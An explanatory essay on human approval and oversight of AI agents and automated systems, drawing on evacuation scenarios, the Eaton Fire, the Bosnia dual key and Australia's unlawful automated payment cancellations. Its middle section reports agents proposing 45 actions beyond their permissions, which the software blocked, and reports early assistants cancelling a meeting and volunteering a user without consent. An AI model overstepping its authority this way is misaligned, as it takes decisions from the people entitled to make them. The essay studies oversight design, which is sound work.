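ChainIT's protocol requires human approval for only some transactions. An organisation sets limits within which an agent may act alone, and the software requests approval when a proposal falls outside them, for example because the payee is new or the amount is too high. The stated reason is that confirming every transaction would make the delegation meaningless.

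In one example, a company's governing body lets Jane, the finance director, approve payments of up to $100,000, but requires a second approver above $25,000. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent pays a $3,800 invoice on its own. For a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, both Jane and a second person must approve the exact digest of that payment, and their approval does not expand the agent's authority for the next one.

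The agent could therefore make five payments of $5,000 in a month without anyone reviewing them. The human decision behind these payments is Jane's grant, a form of pre-authorisation. A county might accept this for hotel rooms, where a mistake costs a limited sum. It would be hard to justify for evacuation orders, which have no obvious equivalent of a small, familiar payment to a known supplier.

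The protocol also requires approvers to have their own authority for the transaction. The paper acknowledges that an authorised person may still be deceived about an invoice, that an official source may supply false data, and that an attacker may take over an agent while the agent can still use its key.

### Evacuation approval in an agent-based system

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) applies an approval gate to an emergency scenario involving several agencies. The lead agency runs separate agents for sorting reports, managing vehicles and equipment, assessing the site and communicating with partners. Most exchanges between agents and tools pass through a layer called the agent mesh, which can allow, block or alter an action, or refer it to a person.

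A chemical leaks at a building that the system has already prioritised for medical evacuation. The software adds an agent for hazardous materials, which its written limits permit. That agent can't identify the chemical, so it consults a neighbouring agency's agent. The two agents work as peers, and each agency still governs its own agent and controls which data may leave.

The agents then recommend evacuating several city blocks. Evacuation orders always need human approval in this system, so the mesh stops the order and shows the incident commander the assessments and reasons behind it. She has a limited time to respond, and the system continues to dispatch standard equipment without her approval.

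If the commander approves the evacuation but adds another block, Luo and Leon-Garcia let execution resume with her modified order. In a system with digests, her change should produce a new version for her to confirm, because otherwise the action would match no approval. Her change could also affect other agencies. For example, the police might have agreed to close the roads around the original blocks, but nobody would yet have asked them about the extra one.

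Their prototype tested only part of this:

| Element | Status |
|---|---|
| Stopping an action for approval | Demonstrated, but a script approved the requests |
| Adding the hazardous-materials agent within set limits | Demonstrated |
| Refusing actions outside an agent's permissions | Demonstrated |
| Commander reads the evidence and enlarges the area | Illustrated only |
| Consulting another agency's agent | Illustrated only |
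| Each agency governing its own agent | Illustrated only |

The prototype ran as a single process, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran the emergency scenario 50 times, with an average of about four approval stops per run. In half of the runs, they showed every agent the full list of tools but left its permissions unchanged. The agents proposed 45 actions outside their permissions in these runs, and the software carried out none. Luo and Leon-Garcia do not present the counts as a security evaluation. Because the approvals were scripted, the runs also do not show how a commander would judge the requests or how long she would take.

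In one set of 25 emergency runs, no two followed the same sequence of steps. A commander who approved the general procedure could not have foreseen the path the agents would take, which is a good reason to attach approval to each consequential action.

### When one agency approves and another refuses

Suppose the commander approves the evacuation and the police agree to close the river road, but the transport manager refuses to send buses because his drivers have reached their legal limit on hours. His refusal covers only the buses, but the commander may have approved the evacuation assuming that people without cars would have transport.

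If each official approves a digest of the whole plan, removing the buses voids every approval, and all the officials have to approve the plan again. If each approves a digest of only their own part, the other officials' approvals remain valid, and the software may go ahead with an evacuation that leaves some residents waiting at bus stops.

It would be better for each approval to cover the official's own part and any conditions she specifies. The commander might approve the evacuation "provided at least eight buses are available". If the transport agency refused, the order would return to her, while the police approval, which has no such condition, would remain valid. She could seek buses from a school district, ask the fire service to help residents leave, or order the evacuation anyway.

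As with a red card, the software should pass on the reason for a refusal rather than simply look for another office that will approve the request. The commander has different options if no drivers are available until six than if the road to the depot is under water.

### Agreeing before anyone acts

Two-phase commit is one of two standard engineering methods for an action that spans several systems. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes it as the basis of transactions across different kinds of resource. In the preparation phase, a coordinating program checks whether each participant can do its part. Once a participant confirms, it must hold whatever it needs and can no longer back out. In the commit phase, the coordinator instructs all participants to proceed if every one has confirmed, and otherwise to release what they are holding.

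In the flood, the transport agency would reserve ten buses, the police would reserve officers for the barriers, and the emergency office would prepare the alert. If the transport manager refused, the officers would stand down, and no resident would have received an alert about buses that were not coming.

The method suits public agencies less well than databases. A database can hold a record for a few milliseconds, but the police may have to keep officers idle for half an hour while a manager considers a request. A police supervisor may also be unable to promise that her officers will stay if someone reports a shooting. Like joint approval, the method would let a shortage of buses block the whole evacuation.

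If the coordinator fails after every participant has agreed, the participants do not know whether to proceed. The transport agency would be holding ten buses while it waited for a county server that had lost power. It could release them after ten minutes, but the police might already have received the instruction to go ahead, so someone would have to check by phone or radio.

### Acting in turn and compensating

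The alternative is a saga, which *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. Each participant completes its own part. If a later part fails, the system tries to undo the earlier ones with further actions, called compensation. For example, if the police close the road and the buses set off but the alert then fails, the agencies recall the buses and reopen the road.

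The *Janus* (2026) system compensates for steps in the reverse order of their dependencies, so the buses would leave the closed road before the police reopened it to other traffic. Its coordinator also records each step before acting on it, so it can resume from the record after a crash.

*Accompanist* (2026) defines a saga by a guarantee that either every part eventually succeeds or the system rolls all of them back. That guarantee is too optimistic outside a database, because compensation is a new action that can itself fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* adds that compensation does not necessarily reverse every consequence. For example, reopening the road does not give back the hour that a nurse lost on a detour. Few designs for long-running agents address this problem. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

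Two recent designs differ on whether authorising an action also authorises its compensation. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a policy that authorises an action under some condition also authorises its compensation if the condition later ceases to hold. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation.

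Implicit authorisation is reasonable for releasing unused money or an unused bus. But by the time the alert fails, some buses may have residents on board and others may be on their way to a care home. An automatic recall could leave people in the path of the water, so the transport manager should decide whether to recall the buses, after consulting the commander. Separate authorisation seems the better default between agencies, with pre-authorisation for steps that cannot hurt anyone.

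### Leaving irreversible actions until last

Neither method can take back an alert that people have read. *Atomix* (2026) gives a travel-booking example in which the agent can get a refund on a flight hold and cancel a hotel for a fee, but cannot unsend the confirmation email. *Atomix* lets tools run when the agent calls them but makes their effects permanent only when the whole transaction can settle. The *Five-Plane* architecture sorts actions by whether they can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for those that cannot be compensated.

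An irreversible action does the most harm when something it depends on fails afterwards. Suppose the police agree to a closure 95% of the time and the transport agency agrees to send buses 90% of the time, independently of each other. If the emergency office announces both in an alert before either agency has answered, the alert will be false in 14.5% of cases (1 − 0.95 × 0.9). If it waits for both to agree, a refusal can't make the alert false, although a bus may still break down.

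The agencies can combine the two methods. They first collect everyone's approval and reserve the buses and officers, as in two-phase commit. They then act in turn, starting with what they can most easily undo. The police close the road, the buses set off, and the alert goes out last. If a plan contains two irreversible actions, only one can come last, so the agencies especially need every approval before the first of them begins.

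This order is wrong for any step that does not depend on the earlier ones. An alert that tells people to drive out by the hill road is useful with or without buses, and holding it back would only delay residents. The emergency office could send it as soon as the commander approves the evacuation and announce the buses in a second message, though people may then get more alerts than they will read. Waiting can also be irreversible, because nobody can drive out once the river covers the road. The commander should therefore set a time after which the alert goes out even if the transport manager has not replied.

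## Deciding when there is no time to wait for a person

A commander may set a time at which an alert goes out even if the transport manager has not answered. If that time is too early, the manager has no real chance to reply, and if it is too late, residents lose the hour they needed to drive out. The right time depends on how long approvals usually take, how much better the outcome is when a person decides, and how quickly delay becomes dangerous.

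### How approvals add delay

Suppose one official handles every request at an approval gate. On average, λ requests arrive per hour and she can decide μ per hour. If the arrivals and her decision times both vary at random, the mean time a request spends at the gate, including the queue and the decision itself, is

*1 / (μ − λ)* hours.

If a reviewer can decide an average of 20 requests an hour (μ = 20) and an average of 15 arrive (λ = 15), a request takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours, or 12 minutes. The decision itself takes an average of three minutes, and the request spends the other nine in the queue. A proposal that needs three such approvals in sequence takes an average of 36 minutes.

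| Requests per hour | Share of her time in use | One gate | Three gates in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 180 minutes |

When requests rise by a fifth, from 15 to 18 an hour, the delay becomes two and a half times as long. An agency that tests its gates on a quiet day may therefore find nothing wrong with them.

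The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that decision times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that a single official takes requests in order of arrival and has done so long enough for the queue to settle. If λ is not below μ, the queue keeps growing. For three gates, each official's decision times must also be independent of the others'.

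The assumption of steady arrivals fails most obviously in emergencies. If the software splits the flooded district into 50 zones and sends the commander 50 evacuation orders at two in the morning, she will approve the last one at about 4:30, even if she does nothing else. Some requests also take much longer than the mean. At a gate with a mean of 12 minutes, about one request in twelve takes more than half an hour.

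Agencies can shorten these delays without removing anyone's approval. At 18 requests an hour, a second official working from the same queue would cut the mean delay from 30 minutes to under four, provided both officials have the same authority. Asking three officials at once instead of in sequence would reduce 36 minutes to about 22 if their delays were independent, because the proposal would wait only for the slowest. The software could also put urgent requests first, but other requests would then wait longer, and whoever writes the priority rule would be deciding which district has to wait.

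### Planning when to ask, wait, buy time or act

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and volunteered their users for presentations. Each member of the researchers' group at the University of Southern California had one. The assistants learned from past choices when to ask their users and when to decide alone. At first, an assistant that had asked its user waited indefinitely for an answer, even while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room.

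The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the limit had expired. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence planned in advance that specifies who gets the decision, for how long, and what happens if they do not make it. In their notation, H(5)A means that a human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the software agent. The sequence can also include a step, written D, that allows more time by changing the plan, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes. HDA means that the agent asks the person, delays the meeting if she does not answer, and makes the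 decision itself only if she still has not answered later.

The software compares strategies by their expected value, which depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely each is to answer by a given time, how much the delay would harm the rest of the team, and how much disruption it would cause to gain more time. These quantities vary a lot. On average, users answered in about five minutes at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when asked whether to give a presentation, so no single time limit could suit all three.

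Gaining time is most useful when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. Extra time is wasted if the person is unlikely to reply at all, and unnecessary if she is about to reply. A flood can't be delayed, but the transport agency can have drivers start their engines, and the emergency office can tell residents to pack. Both steps reduce the harm from each further minute of waiting. Telling residents to pack is a public message, so it needs its own authorization.

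The revised assistants ran continuously for several months and made many thousands of decisions about when to ask a person. Scerri and colleagues report that the decisions were consistently sensible, but they were assessing their own system, and its worst possible mistake was wasting a few coworkers' morning.

Their model also treats anyone capable of making a decision as eligible to make it, which a public agency can't do. H(5)A is lawful for an evacuation order only if someone has validly authorised the software to issue it. Otherwise, the sequence has to end with another official or with no order at all. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests extending such strategies to today's AI agents, with models that account for permissions, reversibility and whether a human is available. It adds that agents should still respect the limits their users have chosen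 as they become more autonomous. The research assistants already let users forbid particular actions or insist on making particular decisions themselves.

### When to stop waiting

A simple rule follows from the same reasoning. Suppose the software has asked the commander and she has not answered after *t* minutes. Let *h* be her answer rate, the chance per minute that she answers if she has not already done so. Let *G* be the gain from having her answer instead of the software's, and let *c(t)* be the loss per minute of delay at time *t*.

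The software can act now or wait for a very short further time, *dt*. If it waits, there is a chance *h dt* of getting an answer worth *G* more, so the expected benefit is *hG dt*. The delay costs *c(t) dt*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

*hG > c(t)*

and the software should stop when the two sides are equal. This works if the cost of delay keeps rising and the other quantities do not, because waiting then never becomes worthwhile again.

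Suppose the answer rate is 0.1 a minute, the gain is 30 and the cost of delay is 0.2*t* a minute. The left side is 0.1 × 30 = 3, and 0.2*t* reaches 3 at 15 minutes. By then, 78% of answers will have come (1 − e^−1.5). Other limits do worse:

| Time limit | Expected gain compared with acting at once |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10.0 |
| 15 minutes | 14.5 |
| 30 minutes | 12.5 |
| None | 10.0 |

In this example, a five-minute limit is exactly as bad as waiting forever. With the short limit, the system misses too many answers, and with no limit, the rare long silences do great harm.

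If each extra minute of delay does the same harm as the last, the rule does not set a time to stop waiting. Scerri and colleagues similarly prove that if the harm from delay does not accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, the software should leave the decision with the person indefinitely, provided it was right to ask her in the first place. A benefit application might meet these conditions if the harm from delay grows at a constant rate, but a flood decision would not, because the harm accelerates as the river rises.

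The answer rate often falls as the silence continues, because silence is evidence that the person is asleep or out of range. If there is a one-in-five chance that the commander will never see the request, and the other figures stay the same, the software should stop waiting after about nine minutes instead of 15. It could justifiably wait longer if it had confirmation that she had opened the request.

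*G* is the hardest number to set. Someone has to compare the harm of evacuating a district unnecessarily with the harm of evacuating it late, and estimate how often the commander would avoid a mistake that the software would make. If *G* doubles to 60, the wait doubles to 30 minutes. Setting *G* is a judgement about public safety, so the authority with the power to evacuate should make it, even if a supplier does the arithmetic.

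### The Los Angeles fires

The Eaton Fire began on the evening of 7 January 2025 in the mountains above Altadena, a community in Los Angeles County, while the county was already fighting the Palisades Fire. High winds grounded all aircraft by 6:45 p.m., so commanders could not watch the fire from above. The first evacuation orders and warnings in Altadena reached only as far west as Lake Avenue. According to LAist, all but one of the 19 people who died in the fire were west of that street.

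The county's emergency office sent evacuation messages when the commanders at the incident directed it to. Los Angeles County published this sequence from the review that its supervisors had commissioned:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January, 7:26 p.m. | Incident Command directs the first evacuation orders |
| 10:50 p.m. | Earliest reports of fire west of Lake Avenue, at places that do not appear in the later damage records |
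| 8 January, 12:55 a.m. | First confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | A field crew reports by radio that the fire appears to be moving west |
| About 3:00 a.m. | Incident Command directs further orders and warnings |
| 3:25 a.m. | The emergency office sends them, starting with areas west of Lake Avenue |
| After 5:00 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

The alert came 67 minutes after the radio report. Choosing the zones and passing them on took about 42 minutes, and sending the messages took the other 25. Faster alerting software could have shortened only the second part. The 67 minutes don't include the time between the first confirmed building fire and the radio report, when the commanders believed that every area at risk had already received a warning or an order.

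*After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), by the consulting firm McChrystal Group, found that policies on who could decide on evacuation warnings and orders were "unclear and contradictory". It attributed the problems to a series of weaknesses in authority, procedures and resources, and found no single point of failure. The emergency office had 37 full-time employees for the whole county. Thomas Cova, who studies evacuations, told FireRescue1 that the review had not explained why the alerts for west Altadena came so late.

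In one disputed part of the review, fire department staff in the field recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, evacuation orders for the Altadena foothills as far as La Cañada. Staff at Unified Command did not recall this. If the field staff were right, they had proposed the order more than three hours before the county sent it.

A May 2026 amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) added evidence from the phones. The call took place at 11:23 p.m. Text messages at 11:30 and 11:32 listed only two zones, both already under evacuation orders, and did not mention Altadena or La Cañada. The amendment concludes that the texts do not confirm the suggestion, and it changes none of the review's findings.

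The texts came from a second investigation, which the fire department had requested. Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) goes further than the amendment. It concludes that the conversation concerned Sierra Madre, to the east, and rejects the claim that commanders failed to order the western evacuation sooner. But the texts can't establish what people said on the phone. If the field staff had made the proposal through a system that recorded it, the time and the answer, nobody would have had to reconstruct it 16 months later. The state's attorney general has also opened an investigation into the county's response, according to Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*.

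Both reviews point out that the 3:25 alert came more than an hour and a half before the main fire front. That is weak evidence that it was early enough, because the wind carried embers far ahead of the front. Small fires reached west Altadena in the early morning, and at least one building there had been burning since before one o'clock.

Citygate Associates note that in January 2025 the county had no policy of warning zones next to those under evacuation orders, though commanders sometimes did so. With a standing rule to warn them, software could have sent the warnings as soon as a commander approved each order. Depending on which zones were under orders, residents west of Lake Avenue might have received a warning hours before anyone at the command post knew the fire was moving towards them. They might also have received a warning for a fire that never came, and more people might then ignore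 the next warning.

### Two keys in Bosnia

In Bosnia in the 1990s, unlike in Los Angeles, the rule about who could decide was clear, but it required agreement between the United Nations, which had peacekeepers on the ground, and NATO, which had aircraft overhead. When Bosnian Serb forces threatened to cut the last government-held road out of Sarajevo in August 1993, NATO offered air strikes.

The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999) describes the arrangement that followed. The UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power. Each air strike then needed the agreement of both the UN force commander and NATO's southern commander, a requirement that became known as the "dual key". Unlike the holder of a red card, either organisation could prevent the strike altogether.

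The peacekeepers first asked for air support on 12 March 1994, when a Serb tank was shelling Bihać and some rounds landed near French troops. The battalion commander passed the request to his headquarters, but approval took so long that no aircraft attacked. The following year, as Serb forces closed in on Srebrenica, the Dutch battalion also asked for support. According to the FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone*, officers at UN headquarters in Tuzla and then Sarajevo approved one such request and passed it to a third UN headquarters in Zagreb, while the UN's civilian envoy was in Dubrovnik.

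The UN's chronology records that a request was discouraged on 8 July and deferred on 10 July. Srebrenica fell on 11 July amid confusion about air support, and Serb forces killed thousands of men and boys in the days that followed. People who had been involved in these decisions agreed at a later conference that the dual key was cumbersome and had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015).

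The UN nevertheless had a serious reason to hold the second key. The Secretary-General had objected to air strikes "at times and places of NATO's choosing" because the UN was responsible for its people on the ground, who would still be there after the aircraft left. In April 1994, NATO bombed Serb positions twice during the attack on Goražde. The shelling stopped both times, but days later Serb forces took about 150 UN personnel hostage. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, a UN general observed that the Serbs took hostages both in reaction to air strikes and to prevent them.

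NATO also used its key to protect the people it had put at risk. On 16 April a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft over Goražde. NATO commanders complained that the UN had asked the pilot to pass over the target several times to confirm that the tank was attacking. NATO's southern commander then refused to approve any more strikes on tactical targets such as individual tanks. Neither organisation could judge the risk to the other's people as well as the risk to its own.

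The approval procedure was not to blame for every strike that did not happen. It caused the delay at Bihać, but at Goražde the UN commander at first opposed using force to deter the attack and tried to negotiate a ceasefire, so he would probably have refused a request that reached him in seconds. Software can speed up an approval process, but it cannot remove a delay caused by a commander's opposition to using force. The United Nations report also comes from an organisation examining its own failure, under a Secretary-General who had run its peacekeeping department for much of the period, though the report accepts a share of the responsibility.

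The UN could have kept its key but given it to someone closer to the fighting. When peacekeepers are under direct fire, the people at risk from a strike are largely the people asking for it, so there is a strong case for letting their local commander give the UN's approval. A broader bombing campaign might lead to hostage-taking elsewhere in the country, so that decision belonged with someone who knew the situation across the whole country.

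### Alternatives to waiting

Agencies can choose among several arrangements when waiting for an approval would do too much harm. These arrangements differ mainly in when a person decides and what happens if nobody answers.

| Arrangement | When a person decides | If nobody answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-authorisation | Before the emergency, for a class of actions | The action goes ahead if the conditions hold | The case may differ from what the approver imagined |
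| Veto window | In a fixed period before the action | The action goes ahead | Silence may mean that nobody saw it |
| Timed escalation | Before the action | The request moves to the next official | Everyone on the list may be unreachable |
| Emergency stop | While the action is under way | The action continues | Some effects have already occurred |

#### Pre-authorisation

Pre-authorisation removes the wait, so it suits actions that are urgent, foreseeable and limited in their consequences. Software must be able to check the conditions for acting. It can check whether a river gauge has passed four metres, but if the condition is "residents are in serious danger", the software has to make the judgement that the official was supposed to make.

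NATO's governing council gave conditional approval of this kind in April 1994. It authorised its southern commander to attack Serb heavy weapons within 20 kilometres of Goražde unless the attacks on the town stopped immediately, Serb forces pulled back three kilometres by a stated hour, and relief convoys could enter. This gave NATO's political approval in advance, but under the dual key the UN commander still had to agree before aircraft attacked. A system that spans several agencies can stall in the same way if only one of them has approved its part beforehand.

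Publishing conditions can also change people's behaviour. The UN force commander in Bosnia drew up specific criteria for requesting air power but did not want them published, because the warring parties might then keep their attacks just below the threshold. Unlike a river, a fraudster can adapt to a published trigger, such as the amount at which a welfare agency's software suspends payments. Agencies may therefore have good reason to keep some thresholds confidential, but the people affected will then find it harder to check whether the software applied them correctly.

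#### Veto windows and timed escalation

A short veto window is close to automatic action, even though it looks like a compromise between automatic action and approval. With the answer rate of 0.1 a minute used above, a five-minute window closes before the commander has answered in 61% of cases. The window would have to last 23 minutes to give her a 90% chance of answering in time. The software should at least distinguish an official who opened the proposal and let it go ahead from one whose phone never received it. In the second case nobody has been asked, so the software should escalate the request instead of acting.

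Timed escalation passes an unanswered request to the next person and never treats silence as consent. Suppose a commander and two deputies get five minutes each, in turn, and all answer at the same rate. If the request disappears from each person's phone when it moves to the next, one of them answers within 15 minutes in 78% of cases, the same as waiting 15 minutes for the commander alone. If it stays open for everyone it has reached, the figure rises to 95%, because all three can answer in the last five minutes. The first valid answer then has to close the request for the others.

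Escalation also helps when the first official is asleep, a case the calculation leaves out, but only if everyone on the list has the authority to decide. The designers still have to choose a default for when no one on the list answers. For an evacuation, that might be a warning that people can act on voluntarily. For a decision to cancel someone's benefits, the default should normally be to keep paying.

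#### Emergency stops

An emergency stop lets a person interrupt software that is already acting. How much damage it prevents depends on how fast the software acts and how quickly the person notices the error and responds. If the software sends an alert every ten seconds and she needs 90 seconds to notice and respond, nine more alerts will go out. During the Kenneth Fire, staff cancelled the mistaken alert in under three minutes, but it had already gone to the whole county.

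Stopping an automated system can itself be dangerous when several agencies are involved. If the emergency office halts its software after the police have closed the river road but before the buses arrive, residents may be unable to leave by car or by bus. The agencies need to agree beforehand what state each part of the system should return to after a stop. They should also distinguish a stop that prevents new actions from one that reverses actions already taken, since the person pressing the button may have authority over only the first.

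An emergency stop is a poor substitute for approval when the action cannot be undone, as with a public alert. A veto window is also a poor substitute when the official is likely to be busy.

### Whether advance approval is still human authority

Missiles can arrive faster than anyone can consider them, so military planners have argued longest about whether a person who approves in advance has decided anything. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it may select and attack targets without further human action. It must stay within limits of time and place that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the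 attack or request an operator's input before continuing.

On this view, the commander exercises judgement when she decides where, when and against what to use the weapon. She can make that decision with maps, legal advice and an hour to think, while an operator approving each shot against incoming missiles may have seconds. Similarly, a transport manager who spends an afternoon deciding when software may send his buses has probably considered the question more carefully than a night manager could at three in the morning. California's standing evacuation orders rest on similar reasoning.

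*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, defines meaningful human involvement as a lasting ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces. It says people can exercise this ability either at the point of decision or through "upstream design authority". It also says that time-sensitive operations can use more autonomy if there are safeguards.

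But their essay also contains most of the case against advance approval. Annett and Giordano argue that as systems become more autonomous, people exercise judgement in design and policy, and no longer deliberate at the point of action. The delays that once slowed commanders also gave them time to reflect. Responsibility spreads among those who design, authorise and use a system, until it is hard to tell who is in command. They propose compulsory human checkpoints when a situation passes set thresholds, and decision logs that others can audit. The essay reports no test of this framework, so it does not show where the thresholds should be.

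The disagreement depends largely on how well the approver could foresee the particular action. Suppose the transport manager allows up to ten buses to go to a named district when a specified gauge passes four metres. He knows almost everything that matters about what will happen, except when it will happen. If the incident commander instead allows software to evacuate whatever streets its model predicts will flood, she has approved a method, and she can't know whether it will clear three streets or 3,000 homes, or whether the only way out will cross a closed bridge.

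The official who gives the first approval seems to be exercising authority over the action itself. The second approval is better described as a decision to let the software decide, which the law may not allow if the official has to consider each case personally, as in *Adams*.

Advance approval can also go out of date. A UN commander who had approved air strikes in early April 1994 would have had good reason to reconsider two weeks later, with 150 hostages in Serb hands, even if every written condition still held. A pre-authorisation therefore needs an expiry date and a list of events that suspend it. The transport manager's promise of ten buses might be sensible in winter but impossible to keep on a school morning, when all the agency's buses are already carrying children.

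## Whether the person named actually decides

An approval process can also go out of date when the law behind it changes. This happened in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software under which people on unemployment payments lose money for missing appointments, job searches and other compulsory tasks. For more than two years, an official examined each case before the software cancelled a payment under one provision, but nobody made the decision the provision required.

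### An Australian cancellation, step by step

Each case involves three organisations. A contractor called an employment services provider approves the job seeker's plan, decides whether she had a valid reason for missing a task and, if she had none, records a demerit. After five demerits, an officer at Services Australia, the payment agency, assesses whether she is capable of meeting the plan's requirements. If she is, she enters a penalty zone. She loses one week's payment for her first failure there without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for her second. A third leads to cancellation of her payment, after which she has to wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the overall framework.

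Until 8 April 2022, the officer handling a third failure only had to decide whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the job seeker had none, the law required cancellation. An amendment that took effect that day replaced "must" with "may". According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the officer then also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response to the failure. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

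| Question | Who had to answer it from April 2022 | Who answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Did she miss a task without a valid reason? | Provider | Provider |
| Did she have a reasonable excuse? | Services Australia officer | Services Australia officer |
| Should she lose her payment? | Services Australia officer | Nobody |

The software kept cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, and the officers did not consider the new question either. The program's output legally counted as the departmental secretary's decision, so the record could attribute to the secretary a choice that no person had made.

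DEWR's policy staff meant the amendment to support existing practice and did not expect it to change any process. They assumed the department's lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. In April 2021 Services Australia asked for more detail on the removal of "must" and said a meeting about it was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR repeated that it did not intend the bill to change any process. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of further concerns from Services Australia.

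Later quality checks missed the problem because the people running them shared that assumption. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman could not confirm that anyone had tested it against the Act. A register with a legal citation for each decision would have helped only if someone had reread the cited section after the amendment.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024 and paused these cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning.

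### The number of people affected and the remedies

IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives the number of people affected as 9,642, almost certainly a misreading of 964, which is followed by a footnote mark "2" in the Ombudsman's August report. That report's timeline also gives 964. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published in December, counts 985 unlawful decisions under section 42AF(2), the amended provision, affecting 964 people.

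Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the July pause. Those cancellations came under section 42AM, which applies when someone with a suspended payment does not meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks. Information Age, a technology publication, puts the combined total for the two groups at 1,009.

Many more people may have a claim. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers section 42AM cancellations from December 2020 to December 2025, which a software fault generally caused to happen too early. It also covers cancellations for refusing or leaving work from April 2022, where decision-makers may not have used their discretion properly. According to a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), the advocacy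 group Economic Justice Australia estimates that roughly 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally.

By 1 December 2025, 604 of the 964 people had received a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. DEWR compensated only those who, in its view, would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion lawfully. Because no officer had made that decision, DEWR's reviewers had to work out what it would have been, in some cases more than three years later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach unfair, partly because people had to search for old evidence to correct the agencies' error.

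In December 2025 the government announced A$44 million for the framework, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, published in August 2026, DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, said section 42AF(2) would stay paused until safeguards were in place. He expected it to resume in the first quarter of 2027.

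On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed section 42AM cancellations and suspensions for refusing work. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a 'reconnection requirement' within 4 weeks* says the department had improved its notices to explain what people must do, by when, and how to request a review. The Antipoverty Centre, in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), objects that the resumed penalties still allow cancellation "without human oversight". The 2022 Act also required the secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for technology in employment services, but it was still a draft in November 2026.

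### Quasi-automation

In his 2019 article *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Ben Wagner uses the term quasi-automation for a system that is automated except that a person rubber-stamps the output. He examines self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and the moderation of social media posts. EU law requires a person to review each match that software finds in passenger records, but an officer who sees only a flag, and not the reasons for it, may have little information to review. One of Wagner's concerns is that organisations could use such a review to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions.

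His criteria for real human agency include enough time for each decision, suitable qualifications, access to the relevant information, support in doing the work, and the authority to change the outcome. He also considers liability, because a system can make someone answerable for results they do not control.

The Services Australia officers would have met several of these criteria when they decided whether someone had a reasonable excuse. They spoke to the job seeker, could ask for more information, and could reject the provider's finding. They had no comparable control over whether cancellation followed. Someone assessing the officer's job as a whole could easily have concluded that a person was in charge, so agencies should apply Wagner's criteria to each decision point rather than to each job.

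### When oversight rules give false reassurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 survey of 41 such policies, Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the checks these policies expect of them. The policies can still legitimise flawed or controversial software, because having a reviewer makes the software seem safe to use. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the software at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that justification through a democratic process before the agency adopted the system.

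Australia's plan to add human decision-makers is open to this objection. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that providers' records on job seekers appeared minimal and generic. In the assessments investigators reviewed, the outcome depended most on how well the job seeker could argue her own case and how willing she was to discuss her circumstances with a stranger. A new decision-maker with the same records may have the power to keep a job seeker's payment going but not know that she is about to lose her home.

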